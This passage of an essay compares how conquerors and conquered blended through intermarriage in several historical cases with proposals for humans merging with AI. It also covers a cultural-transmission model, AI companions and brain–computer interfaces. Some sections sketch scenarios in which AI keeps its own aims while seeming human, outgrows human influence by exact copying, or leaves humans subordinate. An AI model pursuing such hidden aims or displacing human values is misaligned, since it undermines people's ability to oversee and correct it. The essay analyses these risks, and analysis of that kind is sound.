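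In 523 the soldiers of the Six Garrisons, on the northern frontier, revolted. *Origins of Sui Dynasty (581-589-618)*, a university lecture outline, gives drought as the cause and lists Xianbei, Chinese, Turks and Koreans among the groups in the garrison armies. Soojung Han points to resentment among the "men of Dai", the dynasty's old followers, whom the court had gradually neglected since Xiaowen's reforms. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since hungry soldiers are more likely to turn on a court that already neglects them. The mixed marriages are not the cause in either explanation, but they were part of a programme that shifted favour towards Luoyang and left out armed men on the frontier.

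For a few decades after the revolt, some Chinese were absorbed into Xianbei culture instead. The historian Chen Yinke influentially argued that Gao Huan, whose family founded one of the successor dynasties, was Chinese by descent and Xianbei by culture. Gao's son gave orders in Xianbei. The founder of the Sui dynasty, which reunited China in 589, is even harder to classify. According to LibreTexts' *Ethnicity*, six generations of his ancestors served on the north-western frontier and married into Xianbei families there. As a boy he learned to hunt and ride, and also attended a Confucian school.

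The Xianbei name eventually disappeared and the Chinese one survived. Park writes in *From Barbarians to the Middle Kingdom* that the northern conquerors lost their original culture and customs, and that many also lost the names of their peoples. A plausible reason comes from Holcombe (2020), in *Chinese Identity During The Age Of Division, Sui, And Tang*. Any group could adopt the Chinese written language, institutions and historical memory, and its rulers could then join what people took to be a single line of legitimate sovereigns going back to antiquity. A Xianbei emperor who wanted to rule all of China therefore had a reason to become Chinese apart from marriage. How far "sinicization" is the right word for this remains controversial, as Holcombe (2013) acknowledges in *The Xianbei In Chinese History*. The families that produced the Sui and Tang emperors brought a good deal of steppe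 culture with them.

### The weddings at Susa

In 324 BC, Alexander the Great held a mass wedding at Susa, in what is now south-western Iran. The Greek historian Arrian, writing more than four centuries later from earlier accounts, reports that about eighty of Alexander's companions married Persian and Median noblewomen in Persian ceremonies. Alexander married a daughter of Darius III, the king he had defeated, and gave her sister to his friend Hephaestion so that his children and Hephaestion's would be cousins. He also gave wedding presents to more than ten thousand soldiers who had already married Asian women. The empire they had conquered had a population in the tens of millions.

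Alexander's men all married women from the other side. A. B. Bosworth argued in *Alexander and the Iranians* (1980) that Alexander had no general policy of fusing the two peoples, and the one-way matching supports him. The plan for the children was one-sided too. When Alexander sent his veterans home later that year, he told them to leave behind any children they had with Asian women, to avoid quarrels with their families in Macedonia. He promised to raise the children as Macedonians and return them when they were grown. He died the next year, and nobody knows what became of them.

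For most of the officers' marriages, the ancient sources stop mentioning the wife. Historians often say that most of these marriages ended after Alexander died, which may be right, but this silence doesn't prove it. Craterus, one of his generals, is known to have parted from his bride, Amastris, who then married the ruler of a Greek city on the Black Sea. The clearest exception is Seleucus, who kept his wife Apama. Their son Antiochus I inherited most of Alexander's Asian empire. Antiochus was half Iranian, yet he ruled as a Macedonian king with a Greek-speaking court.

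Neither people absorbed the other. Greek spread through the cities that Alexander's successors founded, but most of the population kept its own languages. An Iranian dynasty later took over Iran. Any lasting effect the marriages had was on one royal family, which followed the father's side.

### Spanish America

About a quarter of a million Spaniards crossed the Atlantic in the sixteenth century. The Indigenous population had probably been in the tens of millions, but disease and the violence of conquest killed most of these people within a few generations. Few of the early emigrants were women, so most mixed children had a Spanish father and an Indigenous mother. The crown explicitly permitted marriages between Spaniards and Indigenous people in 1514, although informal unions were far more common.

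A child's legal position depended heavily on the father. If he married the mother or recognised the child, the child could often grow up as a Spaniard. Many fathers did neither, and from 1549 the crown barred people of mixed descent from public office unless they had a royal licence.

The household language did not settle a child's future here. Garcilaso de la Vega, born in Cusco in 1539 to a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman, learned Quechua from his mother, but he moved to Spain as a young man and wrote his history of the Incas in Spanish. Like Orderic, he was a conqueror's son who grew up speaking his mother's language, but absorption went in opposite directions in their two societies.

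In Paraguay the mothers' language did survive. Spanish settlers there were few and had many children with Guaraní women, and most Paraguayans still speak Guaraní. They are also mostly Catholic and have long lived under a state that Spaniards founded. Elsewhere, Spanish spread more slowly. Missionaries often preached in Indigenous languages, and large parts of the population still spoke them at independence in the early nineteenth century. National governments and schools were responsible for much of the later spread of Spanish.

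Genetic evidence shows how far ancestry and culture could part. Carvajal-Carmona and colleagues (2000), in *Strong Amerind/White Sex Bias and a Possible Sephardic Contribution*, studied people from Antioquia, in north-western Colombia. They compared Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, with mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass to their children. About 94 per cent of the Y chromosomes were European and 1 per cent Indigenous. About 90 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA was Indigenous and 2 per cent European. (African ancestors account for the rest.)

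Nearly everyone in the sample descended from an Indigenous woman through the direct maternal line, though people in Antioquia speak Spanish and are overwhelmingly Catholic. Each of the two markers traces only one line of ancestors, and later work on the same region found mostly European ancestry across the rest of the genome. This is probably because European men kept arriving and having children with local women of mixed descent, while few new Indigenous women joined the population. Antioquia was also unusually isolated, so the figures shouldn't be generalized to all of Latin America.

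### Qing China: a barrier that did not save the language

The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century and ruled it as the Qing dynasty until 1912. With their Mongol and Chinese allies, they belonged to the banners, a hereditary military organisation that made up perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the population. The court briefly allowed marriage between Manchus and Chinese in 1648, then restricted it until 1902. In practice the restriction applied to marriage between banner families and civilians. A banner man could take a civilian Chinese concubine, and their children belonged to the banner, but a banner woman was not supposed to marry a civilian.

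The Manchu language declined anyway. By the eighteenth century, emperors were complaining that bannermen could not speak it properly, even though the state ran Manchu schools and held translation examinations that led to government posts. Banner families in Beijing and the provincial garrisons could pick up Chinese without marrying Chinese women, because they had Chinese servants, bought from Chinese shops and enjoyed Chinese theatre. The Sibe, a related people whom the court posted to a remote garrison in Xinjiang in 1764, still speak a language very close to Manchu. They lived under similar official rules but had far fewer Chinese speakers around them.

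Manchu identity survived the loss of the language. Mark Elliott argues in *The Manchu Way* (2001) that the banner system kept Manchus a distinct people even as they adopted Chinese habits. Children inherited their father's banner status, with its stipend and obligations. More than ten million people in China are registered as Manchu today, and almost none learned Manchu at home.

### What set the direction

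Intermarriage did not determine which side was absorbed, since it accompanied the absorption of the conquerors in England and of many of the conquered in Spanish America. Nor was it necessary for absorption, since Manchus adopted much of Chinese culture while the law kept most of their daughters from marrying Chinese men. The Manchu case fits Gordon's sequence, in which newcomers adopt the culture before they intermarry in large numbers. England fits it less well, because the two sides there were intermarrying while they were still hostile.

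If marriage didn't set the direction, something else must have. The table gives a rough judgement of which side each candidate cause favoured.

| Candidate cause | England | Northern Wei | Susa and after | Spanish America | Qing China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative numbers | Conquered | Conquered | Conquered | Conquered, until the population collapse | Conquered |
| Household language | Probably conquered | Conquerors, at least among the elite | Conquerors in the royal family, otherwise unknown | Often conquered at first | Conquered, after a few generations |
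| Law on children | Neither, among free people | Conquered, after Xiaowen's marriage reform | Conquerors | Conquerors, if the father recognised the child | Conquerors |
| Schooling | Neither, since it was mainly in Latin | Conquered | Conquerors | Conquerors | Both |
| Office-holding | Conquerors | Both | Conquerors | Conquerors | Conquerors, at the top |
| Prestige | Conquerors | Conquered | Conquerors, in the cities | Conquerors | Both |
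| **Identity that survived** | **Conquered** | **Conquered, much changed** | **Both** | **Mostly conquerors' language and religion, in mixed societies** | **Both, but the conquerors lost their language** |

Relative population size predicts which side was absorbed more reliably than any other single cause. The smaller group was eventually absorbed in England and under the Northern Wei, and the Manchus, also a minority, lost their language. Population size is a poor predictor in Spanish America. Epidemics account for some of this, but Indigenous people still outnumbered Spaniards in Mexico and Peru long afterwards. Office-holding is a much worse predictor, because Norman and Manchu families kept the best positions for generations and still lost either their identity or their language.

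The law on children mattered more for what people called themselves than for how they lived. Banner registration preserved the name "Manchu" among people who spoke Chinese. In England, once officials stopped distinguishing Normans from English, a free family gained little legally from remembering it was Norman. Household language had nearly the opposite effect in Paraguay, where it kept Guaraní alive but did not keep the country outside the Spanish church and state.

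Schools seem to need support from the surrounding society to maintain or spread a language. Qing schools could not keep Manchu alive in Chinese-speaking cities, while schools in Latin America taught a language that pupils already needed to deal with officials and employers. Prestige is the hardest cause to test, since it is tempting to judge which culture had more of it by which one won.

A combination of causes explains these cases better than any single cause. Conquerors seem most likely to be absorbed when they are few, live among the conquered and rule through the conquered people's existing institutions. The Normans took over an existing English kingdom, and Xianbei emperors wanted to be counted in the line of Chinese emperors. The Spanish, by contrast, replaced the Aztec and Inca governments and kept receiving officials and priests from Spain, while Alexander's successors built Greek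 cities and recruited settlers to fill them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but with six causes and only five cases, it would be easy to fit a different one.

This history is partly encouraging for merger proposals. AI developers train their systems on human writing, and the systems will at first work inside human firms and governments, so an AI would begin in something like the Normans' position. The history is also discouraging, because the conquered outnumbered their conquerors in most of these cases, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow.

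A group can also adopt another's identity without adopting its values. The Normans' descendants became English and kept the land. A villein in 1180 might have had a lord who called himself English, but he still owed that lord labour and could not leave. If the conquerors mainly wanted estates and rents, they got them and passed them on. An AI that came to speak and think of itself as human could likewise keep its original aims, so how human a merged agent seems would be a poor measure of w, the weight it gives to human values.

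### Unions that people could not refuse

Many of these marriages look much less like reconciliation from the wife's side. After 1066, Archbishop Lanfranc had to decide what to do with English women who had fled to convents because they feared the Normans. Before Henry I could marry Edith, a descendant of the old English kings, in 1100, she had to persuade churchmen that she was not a nun. According to the monk Eadmer, she said her aunt had made her wear a veil to protect her from Norman lust. Her marriage joined the two royal lines and probably did help to reconcile the peoples, though she had spent part of her girlhood hiding from the Normans.

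Conquest supplied wives elsewhere too. Soojung Han records that Lady Helian and the future Empress Dowager Wenming, two prominent women of the Northern Wei court, entered it after the dynasty had defeated their families' states. In Mexico, a defeated Maya town gave Hernán Cortés twenty enslaved women in 1519. One of them, Malintzin, became his interpreter and bore him a son. Cortés later married her to another Spaniard. The pope declared the son legitimate, which improved the boy's prospects.

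The ancestry figures from Antioquia cannot show how many of its founding mothers consented, because marriage, concubinage and rape leave the same pattern in Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA. But the extreme imbalance shows that Indigenous men founded almost none of the population's male lines, which is hard to reconcile with the two groups having met as equals.

Coerced unions could still produce peace, and the children could still love both parents, but neither the peace nor the children's identity is evidence that both sides accepted the terms. A wedding might settle a quarrel between the men of two families while the bride had no say. Ball worries that people may be unable to opt out of augmentation. If refusing an implant meant losing one's livelihood, wide adoption would likewise be weak evidence that people wanted to merge.

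## How mixed families pass on values, and what would take the place of children

The five conquests differed in so many ways that we can't tell from them how much any one cause mattered. In a model, we can change one cause and keep everything else the same. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2000) built a suitable model in *Beyond the Melting Pot* to explain why many ethnic and religious minorities in the United States kept their identities for generations, when most social scientists before 1960 had expected immigrants to blend into a common American culture. Bisin and Verdier traced this persistence to whom people marry and what they teach their children.

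### The Bisin–Verdier model

Suppose every adult in a country identifies with either the conquerors or the conquered. Each couple has one son and one daughter, which keeps the population constant, and children begin with neither identity. A child takes on a trait either from the parents' teaching (direct transmission) or from other people, such as teachers, friends and officials (outside transmission).

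Parents who share a trait pass it on directly with probability d. If they fail, the child copies a random member of the population, who may also have the parents' trait. In mixed families direct transmission always fails, so every child copies someone at random.

Let q be the conquerors' share of the population. Each group has its own d and its own in-marriage rate π, which is the share of its members who marry within the group. The subscript 1 stands for the conquerors and 2 for the conquered. The child of a conqueror father takes the conquerors' identity with probability

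π₁[d₁ + (1 − d₁)q] + (1 − π₁)q = q + π₁d₁(1 − q)

where the square brackets cover fathers who married a fellow conqueror, and (1 − π₁)q covers those who married out. For the child of a conquered father, the probability is

π₂(1 − d₂)q + (1 − π₂)q = q − π₂d₂q

A share q of fathers are conquerors and the rest are not, so the conquerors' share in the next generation is

q′ = q[q + π₁d₁(1 − q)] + (1 − q)[q − π₂d₂q]

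which simplifies to

q′ = q + q(1 − q)(π₁d₁ − π₂d₂)

The equation is Bisin and Verdier's, with d in place of their τ. πd is the chance that a member of a group marries within it and then succeeds in teaching a child directly. The group with the higher πd grows. Random copying, on average, leaves the groups' shares unchanged.

### A thousand adults

Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are conquerors. Half the conquerors marry conquered people, and d is 0.6 for both groups. The 50 mixed marriages take 50 of the 900 conquered adults, so the other 850 marry each other and the conquered group's in-marriage rate is about 0.944. The formula gives

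q′ = 0.1 + 0.09 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.944 × 0.6) ≈ 0.076

The conquerors' share falls from 10 to 7.6 per cent in one generation. In a second hypothetical case, law or prestige leads 80 per cent of the mixed children to take the conquerors' identity, as recognition by a Spanish father could in Spanish America. The table shows the number of children in both cases.

| Parents | Couples | Children | Take the conquerors' identity if mixed children copy at random | Take it if 80 per cent of mixed children do |
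|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conquerors | 25 | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| Both conquered | 425 | 850 | 34 | 34 |
| Mixed | 50 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| **Total** | **500** | **1,000** | **76** | **146** |

The conquerors' share now rises to 14.6 per cent instead of falling, although the marriages are the same. The 50 conquerors who married out have 100 children. If those children copy the surrounding population, which is nine-tenths conquered, only 10 of them side with the conquerors, compared with 80 in this case.

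The conquerors need only 34 out of 100 mixed children to hold their position, because outside transmission gains them 34 children of conquered couples and loses them only 18 of their own. Small differences in how a society treats mixed children can therefore determine which group grows. If half the conquerors married out in every generation, random copying would reduce them to about 2 per cent of the population after five generations, while the 80 per cent rule would make them a majority.

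### Where the model fits conquest badly

Bisin and Verdier assume for simplicity that mixed couples pass on nothing directly, which they call "an extreme assumption." Their results require only that couples who share a trait are better at passing it on than mixed couples are. They cite evidence that supports this weaker claim, such as the finding that children of religiously mixed marriages tend to have weaker religious commitments.

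More importantly, the worked example holds marriage and teaching fixed, whereas people in the full model choose both. Parents want children who share their own trait. Members of a minority know that their surroundings will pull their children towards the majority, so they try harder to marry within the group and to teach their children. Old French aristocratic families host lavish dancing parties, called the *Rallye*, where their children meet suitable partners. In Orthodox Jewish neighbourhoods of New York, matchmakers tell each family how observant the other is. A 1990 survey found that only 3 per cent of Orthodox Jews had married out.

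Because of these efforts, a shrinking minority in the model usually stops shrinking before it disappears. The two shares settle where π₁d₁ equals π₂d₂. In the example, the conquerors couldn't reach that point by teaching alone, since even perfect teaching would leave them at 9.4 per cent if half of them still married out. If they raised d to 0.8, about 73 per cent of them would have to marry within the group to reach it.

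The evidence that minorities behave this way is suggestive. Bisin and Verdier estimated, state by state, how hard American Catholics tried to marry other Catholics, and found less effort where Catholics were more numerous. The pattern was weaker for Jews and unclear for Protestants, and they call the exercise casual and illustrative. Bisin, Topa and Verdier used a fuller statistical model in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (2004), and found that marriage and upbringing in all three groups were consistent with parents strongly preferring children who share their faith.

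The model also assumes "pure" traits, which don't affect a person's economic opportunities, and conquest probably breaks this assumption more seriously. Being Norman or Spanish brought land and office, so a conquered mother might reasonably have wanted her son to count as one of the conquerors. In the model's terms, she would stop trying to pass on her own trait, and d₂ would fall.

The model also gives each child one identity or the other, never a blend, so a society can be mixed even though none of its members are. By contrast, the goal of merger proposals is usually a single agent that gives real weight to both sides.

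### The same terms in a merger

In this comparison, AI systems take the conquerors' place, and a marriage stands for a link between one person and one AI. The figures below illustrate how the terms work and are not a forecast, since nobody knows what the real figures would be.

The share q becomes the proportion of AI among all the agents whose values others might copy. Conquerors were usually few, but AI copies need not be. The in-marriage rate becomes the share of each side that stays unmerged, and it could be very high for AI if companies run most copies without a human partner. For people, d still describes how well unmerged parents pass on their values. For AI, it is close to 1 whenever a company makes another copy of an existing model, because the copy has the same aims as the original. (Training a new model to have the same aims is much less reliable.)

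Exact copying by AI changes the result considerably. Suppose people are now the 10 per cent, half of them merge, and their d is still 0.6, but AI always reproduces its own aims. If the successors of merged pairs copy at random, the human share falls to 4.2 per cent in one generation. To keep it at 10 per cent, 68 of every 100 of those successors would have to adopt human values, twice as many as the conquerors needed in the first example.

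AI could also increase its share while it was still a small minority. The original model assumes that each group's outside influence matches its share of the population, but what a person hears and reads may not match those shares. In their opinion piece *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) write that AI already "shapes what humans see, choose, believe, and do." If AI is the 10 per cent in the first example and supplies half of what the young copy, its share rises from 10 to 26 per cent. Direct transmission accounts for 540 of the 1,000 successors, and 30 of those take the AI's side, as do 230 (half) of the other 460.

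This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts all AI-written text as promoting the AI's values. A language model that helps a priest write a sermon may spread the priest's values very effectively. Even if people were surrounded by AI-written text, it would favour the AI only to the extent that it moved them towards aims that came from the AI.

### A marriage without in-laws

Some people already describe themselves as married to an AI companion. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) argues that the law should not recognize these marriages, even if AI companions become far safer and more capable than today's. One reason is that marriage joins two families, and an AI has no relatives. In-laws share holidays, help during an illness and notice when something is wrong.

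This objection especially weakens the comparison with a dynastic marriage, because a person who married one copy of an AI would have no hold over the other copies. They might have the same aims, but they wouldn't remember the wedding or owe the spouse anything.

The company that runs an AI companion is the closest equivalent to an in-law, but Cheong thinks it is a bad one. It can read the couple's conversations, change the companion's personality or end the relationship, powers that no relative has over a human spouse. Running an openly available model at home would remove much of this control, but the model would still reflect the developer's training choices.

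Cheong also argues that a companion unable to leave provides a service rather than a relationship. This is less convincing as an objection to merging, because many of the unions that followed conquest would fail the same test, and a powerful AI with its own aims might well be able to leave. The person might instead be the one who is stuck, like Brad, the fictional novelist in Cheong's main example. He has built his whole daily life around a companion called Amer and can't give her up without dismantling it.

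*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that the right to marry is fundamental, so an outright ban on marrying robots could be hard to maintain if many people wanted to marry them and the robots had certain abilities. Some jurisdictions might recognise such marriages while others refused. But it would be incoherent to let people marry something that the law still treats as an object.

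Whose values survive may depend less on the marriage itself than on the rules about what comes after it. Cheong would rather give Brad specific legal tools, such as powers of attorney and modified trusts, than a marriage certificate. Those tools could settle who may change Amer once Brad is ill or dead. In that respect they resemble the laws on mixed children after a conquest.

### What would count as a child

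Spouses can disagree for life and still have a child who takes something from each of them. Merging with AI needs an equivalent of the child if the blend is to outlast the original partners, and it isn't obvious what that would be. One test of whether a successor inherits from a partner is whether it would have had different aims if that partner's values or aims had been different. It inherits from both sides if this is true of both the human and the AI.

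An upload fails this test, at least at first. A perfect copy of someone's mind would have that person's values no matter which AI the person had worked with, so it would be more like a clone than a child. People who care only about preserving human values might prefer this. Uploading would also give humans the advantage of exact copying, although it would copy one person's values rather than humanity's.

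The adult who merges is a better candidate to take the place of children, but only if the link affects the person's values. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) describes five levels of integration between people and AI, from using AI for a single task to sharing one continuing stock of representations that guides memory, planning and feeling. Evidence for the deepest level would include both the person's recollections altering the AI's records and the AI's retrieval measurably altering what the person later recalls or infers. Shi says that the middle level, in which person and AI regularly respond to each other in stable routines, is emerging, and that the deepest has not been established.

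Even an adult deeply changed by merging with an AI would be more like a convert than a child of a mixed family, because someone who merges at forty already has values. The changes to that person's brain would be lost at death, so the next generation would have to merge for itself, perhaps with an AI that had kept the same aims through every earlier merger.

An AI fitted to one person can outlive its partner. In Cheong's story, the company selects Brad after interviews, brain scans and trials, and builds Amer around his personality. He spends decades with her and wants her to look after his adopted son when he is gone. Amer inherits from both Brad and the company, though very unequally. A different client would have produced a different Amer, and so would a different company, since the company sets the limits on what she may do and can rewrite her through updates.

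Current technology makes them even more unequal. Cheong explains that most chatbots store their memories of a user outside the model and feed it the relevant ones during a conversation. The company could therefore replace the model and keep the memories. The new model would have the same information about the user but might weigh it quite differently, so the user would have supplied the knowledge, and the company would have supplied the values. Cheong quotes a Reddit user whose "AI husband" of ten months suddenly rejected a declaration of love. The user blamed a change to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the companion.

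A fitted AI could still carry on a person's aims without having any of its own, much as an executor carries out a will. That might be enough for Brad, but it would be a modest achievement for a merger, because the AI would obey him without caring about what he cared about.

A later AI model might learn from the reports, programs and conversations of merged people. These would reflect both the human and the AI partner, so this route passes the test in principle. But each person's contribution would be tiny, and the developer would choose what to include in training and which behaviour to reward.

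### A child with an AI in the home

A human child who grows up with an AI fits the Bisin–Verdier model best. The child is a new person who begins without settled values, will outlive the parents by decades, and can have children.

In Cheong's story, Brad adopts his three-year-old nephew, Christopher, and Amer designs the boy's education. When Christopher is seven, Amer obtains a licence to look after him without human supervision, although two neighbours continue to provide his physical care. He grows up curious and happy until a custody case disrupts his life. Cheong invented him as a sympathetic example to support the argument for legal recognition, so he is not evidence of how children raised this way would turn out.

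It is unclear whether Amer's lessons would count as direct or outside transmission. If she teaches what Brad believes, her lessons are direct transmission, and she raises d by being more patient and available than he is. If she teaches what her manufacturer prefers, she brings outside transmission into the home, where parents used to have the most influence. In a society where AI supplies 90 per cent of the outside influence, a child of two human parents keeps the human trait with probability 0.64 when d is 0.6. If the AI in the home halves d, the probability falls to 0.37. The parents might not notice the change, since the same device would be helping with homework in both cases.

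The inheritance also runs mainly one way. Christopher may inherit a good deal from Amer, but the company's next model doesn't have to inherit anything from Christopher. A mixed family after a conquest could change both peoples because the children might marry into either. A child raised with an AI joins only the human population, so the family won't influence the next AI unless something also ties that AI to the family.

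Parents could pass their AI on to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their child's. Some of this already happens informally, when a child gets a parent's old phone with its apps and subscriptions. The child's device could inherit from one parent or both. Rainey notes that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, usually come from one parent, which avoids conflicts between rival versions. Applying that rule to AI would leave out what the other parent's device had learned. He also warns that governments or religious groups could tamper with what families pass on. Parents would then be passing on those groups' values as if they were the family's own.

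### Becoming one evolutionary individual

Rainey's interest in these devices comes from a larger question, which he later took up with Hochberg, of whether people and AI could combine into a new individual on which natural selection acts as a whole. Separate organisms have done this several times in the history of life. In the best-known case, two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell from which plants and animals descend. For people and AI to do the same, pairs of a person and an AI would have to differ from one another, produce new pairs that resembled them, and succeed or fail as pairs.

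Biologists have shown in the laboratory that outside rules can hold a partnership together. Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of the same bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. The researchers filled 60 small wells with an equal mixture, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture survived.

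In the experiment, the weaker partner persisted for as long as somebody selected for balance, which is encouraging. But it would be hard to find anyone to do this for a merger with AI. A regulator might favour pairs in which the human still had real influence, but a market would favour whichever pairs produced the most, even if they had become almost entirely AI. Rainey expects long-term selection to make such partners depend on each other until the outside rules are no longer necessary. For his bacteria, this prediction comes from theoretical models, and the experiment did not test it.

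In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) distinguishes three ways that AI might enter human evolution. A lasting AI system that doesn't reproduce could change which people do well, without becoming part of a new individual. AI systems that reproduce and evolve could form partnerships with people, as separate species do. In the third case, which he had proposed earlier, children could inherit AI from their parents. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual, though he calls the analysis speculative.

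If people and AI could reproduce only together, they would share a strong interest in the pair's survival. That would give them a reason to become one team, which Altman's argument lacks. They need not have equal influence over the pair, however. When the complex cell formed, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that people could similarly end up essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. This weakens the hope that AI will stay close to human values because it began with human writing. Something that originates in a living thing can still come to harm it or others like it. For example, dogs and Tasmanian devils suffer from contagious cancers that began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one host to another.

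Natural selection would take many human generations to change families in this way, and companies replace their AI models far faster. Rainey's other example, businesses, could change more quickly. Businesses compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If a portable AI system stored all of a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, the firm could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new branch would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the systems that spread most reliably. Rainey thinks such firms would probably select and keep workers who complied with the AI's routines. Those workers could keep their own values out of their work and pass them on to their children, and the firm would still reproduce without those values.

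## What a brain–computer link can carry

Spouses who change each other's values do it by talking, arguing and watching each other for years. A merger by implant would instead rely on a direct link to the brain, which supporters expect to be faster and closer than any connection between spouses. Today's implants carry attempted movements and words impressively well, but they do not carry values.

### From a spike to a cursor

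Wang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies*, divide a BCI into four parts: signal acquisition, processing, output and feedback. With Neuralink's implant, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A robot inserts flexible threads carrying about a thousand electrodes into the motor cortex. When a neuron close to an electrode fires, the voltage there jumps for about a thousandth of a second. Neuroscientists call this jump a spike.
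2. The implant detects spikes and sends the data wirelessly to a computer, which counts the spikes at each electrode in each small fraction of a second.
3. To calibrate the system, the user looks at a target on a screen and tries to move a paralysed hand towards it. The hand stays still but the neurons fire anyway. Software compares the spike counts with the direction in which the user was presumably trying to move.
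4. This comparison produces a decoder, a program that converts new spike counts into cursor movements.
5. The user watches the cursor and corrects it, as people do with a mouse.

In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's speed to the right is a weighted sum

a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + … + aₖnₖ

where nᵢ is the number of spikes at electrode i. The weight aᵢ is large if that electrode tends to be busy when the user tries to move right. Many current decoders are neural networks instead, but they also depend on correlations between spikes and attempted movements. Nobody has to know what any particular neuron is for.

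These correlations drift from day to day, so users have to recalibrate. Neuralink has tried to reduce the problem by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trials. ETV Bharat (2026), reporting in Kannada, quotes the company as saying that some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. In one test, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, engineers moved a model from one participant to another with 99 per cent of its weights frozen, and it still beat the second person's existing decoder. Different people's motor signals may therefore have much in common, though the company ran the test itself and it involved only one pair of people.

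Producing text takes an extra step. BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals, asked two participants to attempt 30 different finger movements. Each movement stood for a key on a virtual keyboard, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A language model then turned the probable letters into a coherent sentence. Speech implants work similarly, but the user attempts to speak and the decoder estimates the sounds.

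Neuralink calls its product Telepathy. The Debrief points out that the product lets patients control devices but not read thoughts or send them to other people.

### The figures so far

Neuralink had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted by Human Progress. By late November 2026 it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a trial that Dent (2026) calls pivotal in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. Regulators rely most on pivotal trials when they decide whether to approve a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational and that the company hasn't said how many people will take part.

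Neuralink's best cursor score is 11.32 bits per second. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, gives the previous record as 10.39, and warns that the figures are the company's own and that laboratories use different tasks. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to the company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The best users are therefore slightly faster than an ordinary person with a mouse, which is a wonderful result for someone who is paralysed but not a reason for anyone else to have surgery.

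Neuralink reports typing speeds of up to 40 words per minute from imagined finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports 22 words, or 110 characters, per minute for the faster of two BrainGate participants, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. That participant could still speak. The other had ALS, could not speak, and typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

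The best evidence that such a device can be part of someone's life comes from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who received a speech implant at UC Davis. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used it independently every day for two years, while working full time. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) had earlier reported his speed as about 32 words per minute. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

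A cursor score in bits per second is easy to misread. In the usual test, the computer lights up one square in a grid and the user has to click on it. Each correct click on a grid of 900 squares earns about 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 would mean a little over one correct click per second. The score measures how quickly a person can select the square the computer chose, so the bits carry no information about what the person wants.

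### Writing to the brain

Writing to the brain is much cruder than reading from it. An electrode can pass a small current that makes nearby neurons fire, but one pulse typically activates hundreds or thousands of cells, including some whose fibres only run past the tip. Reading can tolerate similar imprecision because software can combine weak evidence from many electrodes. To write a thought, engineers would have to know which pattern of firing corresponds to it in that particular brain, then produce the pattern without disturbing much else.

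The sensations that brain implants have produced so far are simple. Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Percepts Evoked with an Intracortical 96-Channel Microelectrode Array*, implanted 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman, who saw points of light and could identify some letters. Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control*, gave a paralysed man a sense of touch for a robotic hand. His median time to complete a task fell from about 21 seconds to 10, though he could feel little more than which finger was touching something and how hard.

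Neuralink's current implant sends data only from the brain to the computer, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes two-way devices as still in research and development. Light may offer a more precise method. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex. The neurons grow into the brain, and the device controls them with light. This design would also avoid pushing threads into the tissue, though a patent doesn't show that it works.

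Stimulation can affect what people want. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, for example, sometimes leaves patients manic or unusually impulsive. But it does this roughly as alcohol does, without conveying anyone else's aims. An AI would need far more precise control to give a person its values through an implant, though it could instead do so by talking to the person.

### The bandwidth argument

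Musk wants a faster link because he thinks bandwidth is what holds people back. The philosopher Robert Long quotes him in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) as saying that people already have a digital extension of themselves, but that its bandwidth is limited. On this view, people have to type with their thumbs, and could merge with AI if they had a faster alternative.

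In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They consider how many different things a person could have done in a given time, allowing for how predictable each action was. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a good guesser can usually predict the next letter, so a typist at 120 words per minute produces about 10 bits per second. They find similar rates for speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and suggest that slow thumbs are not the main limit on human output. The senses, by contrast, take in something like a billion bits per second.

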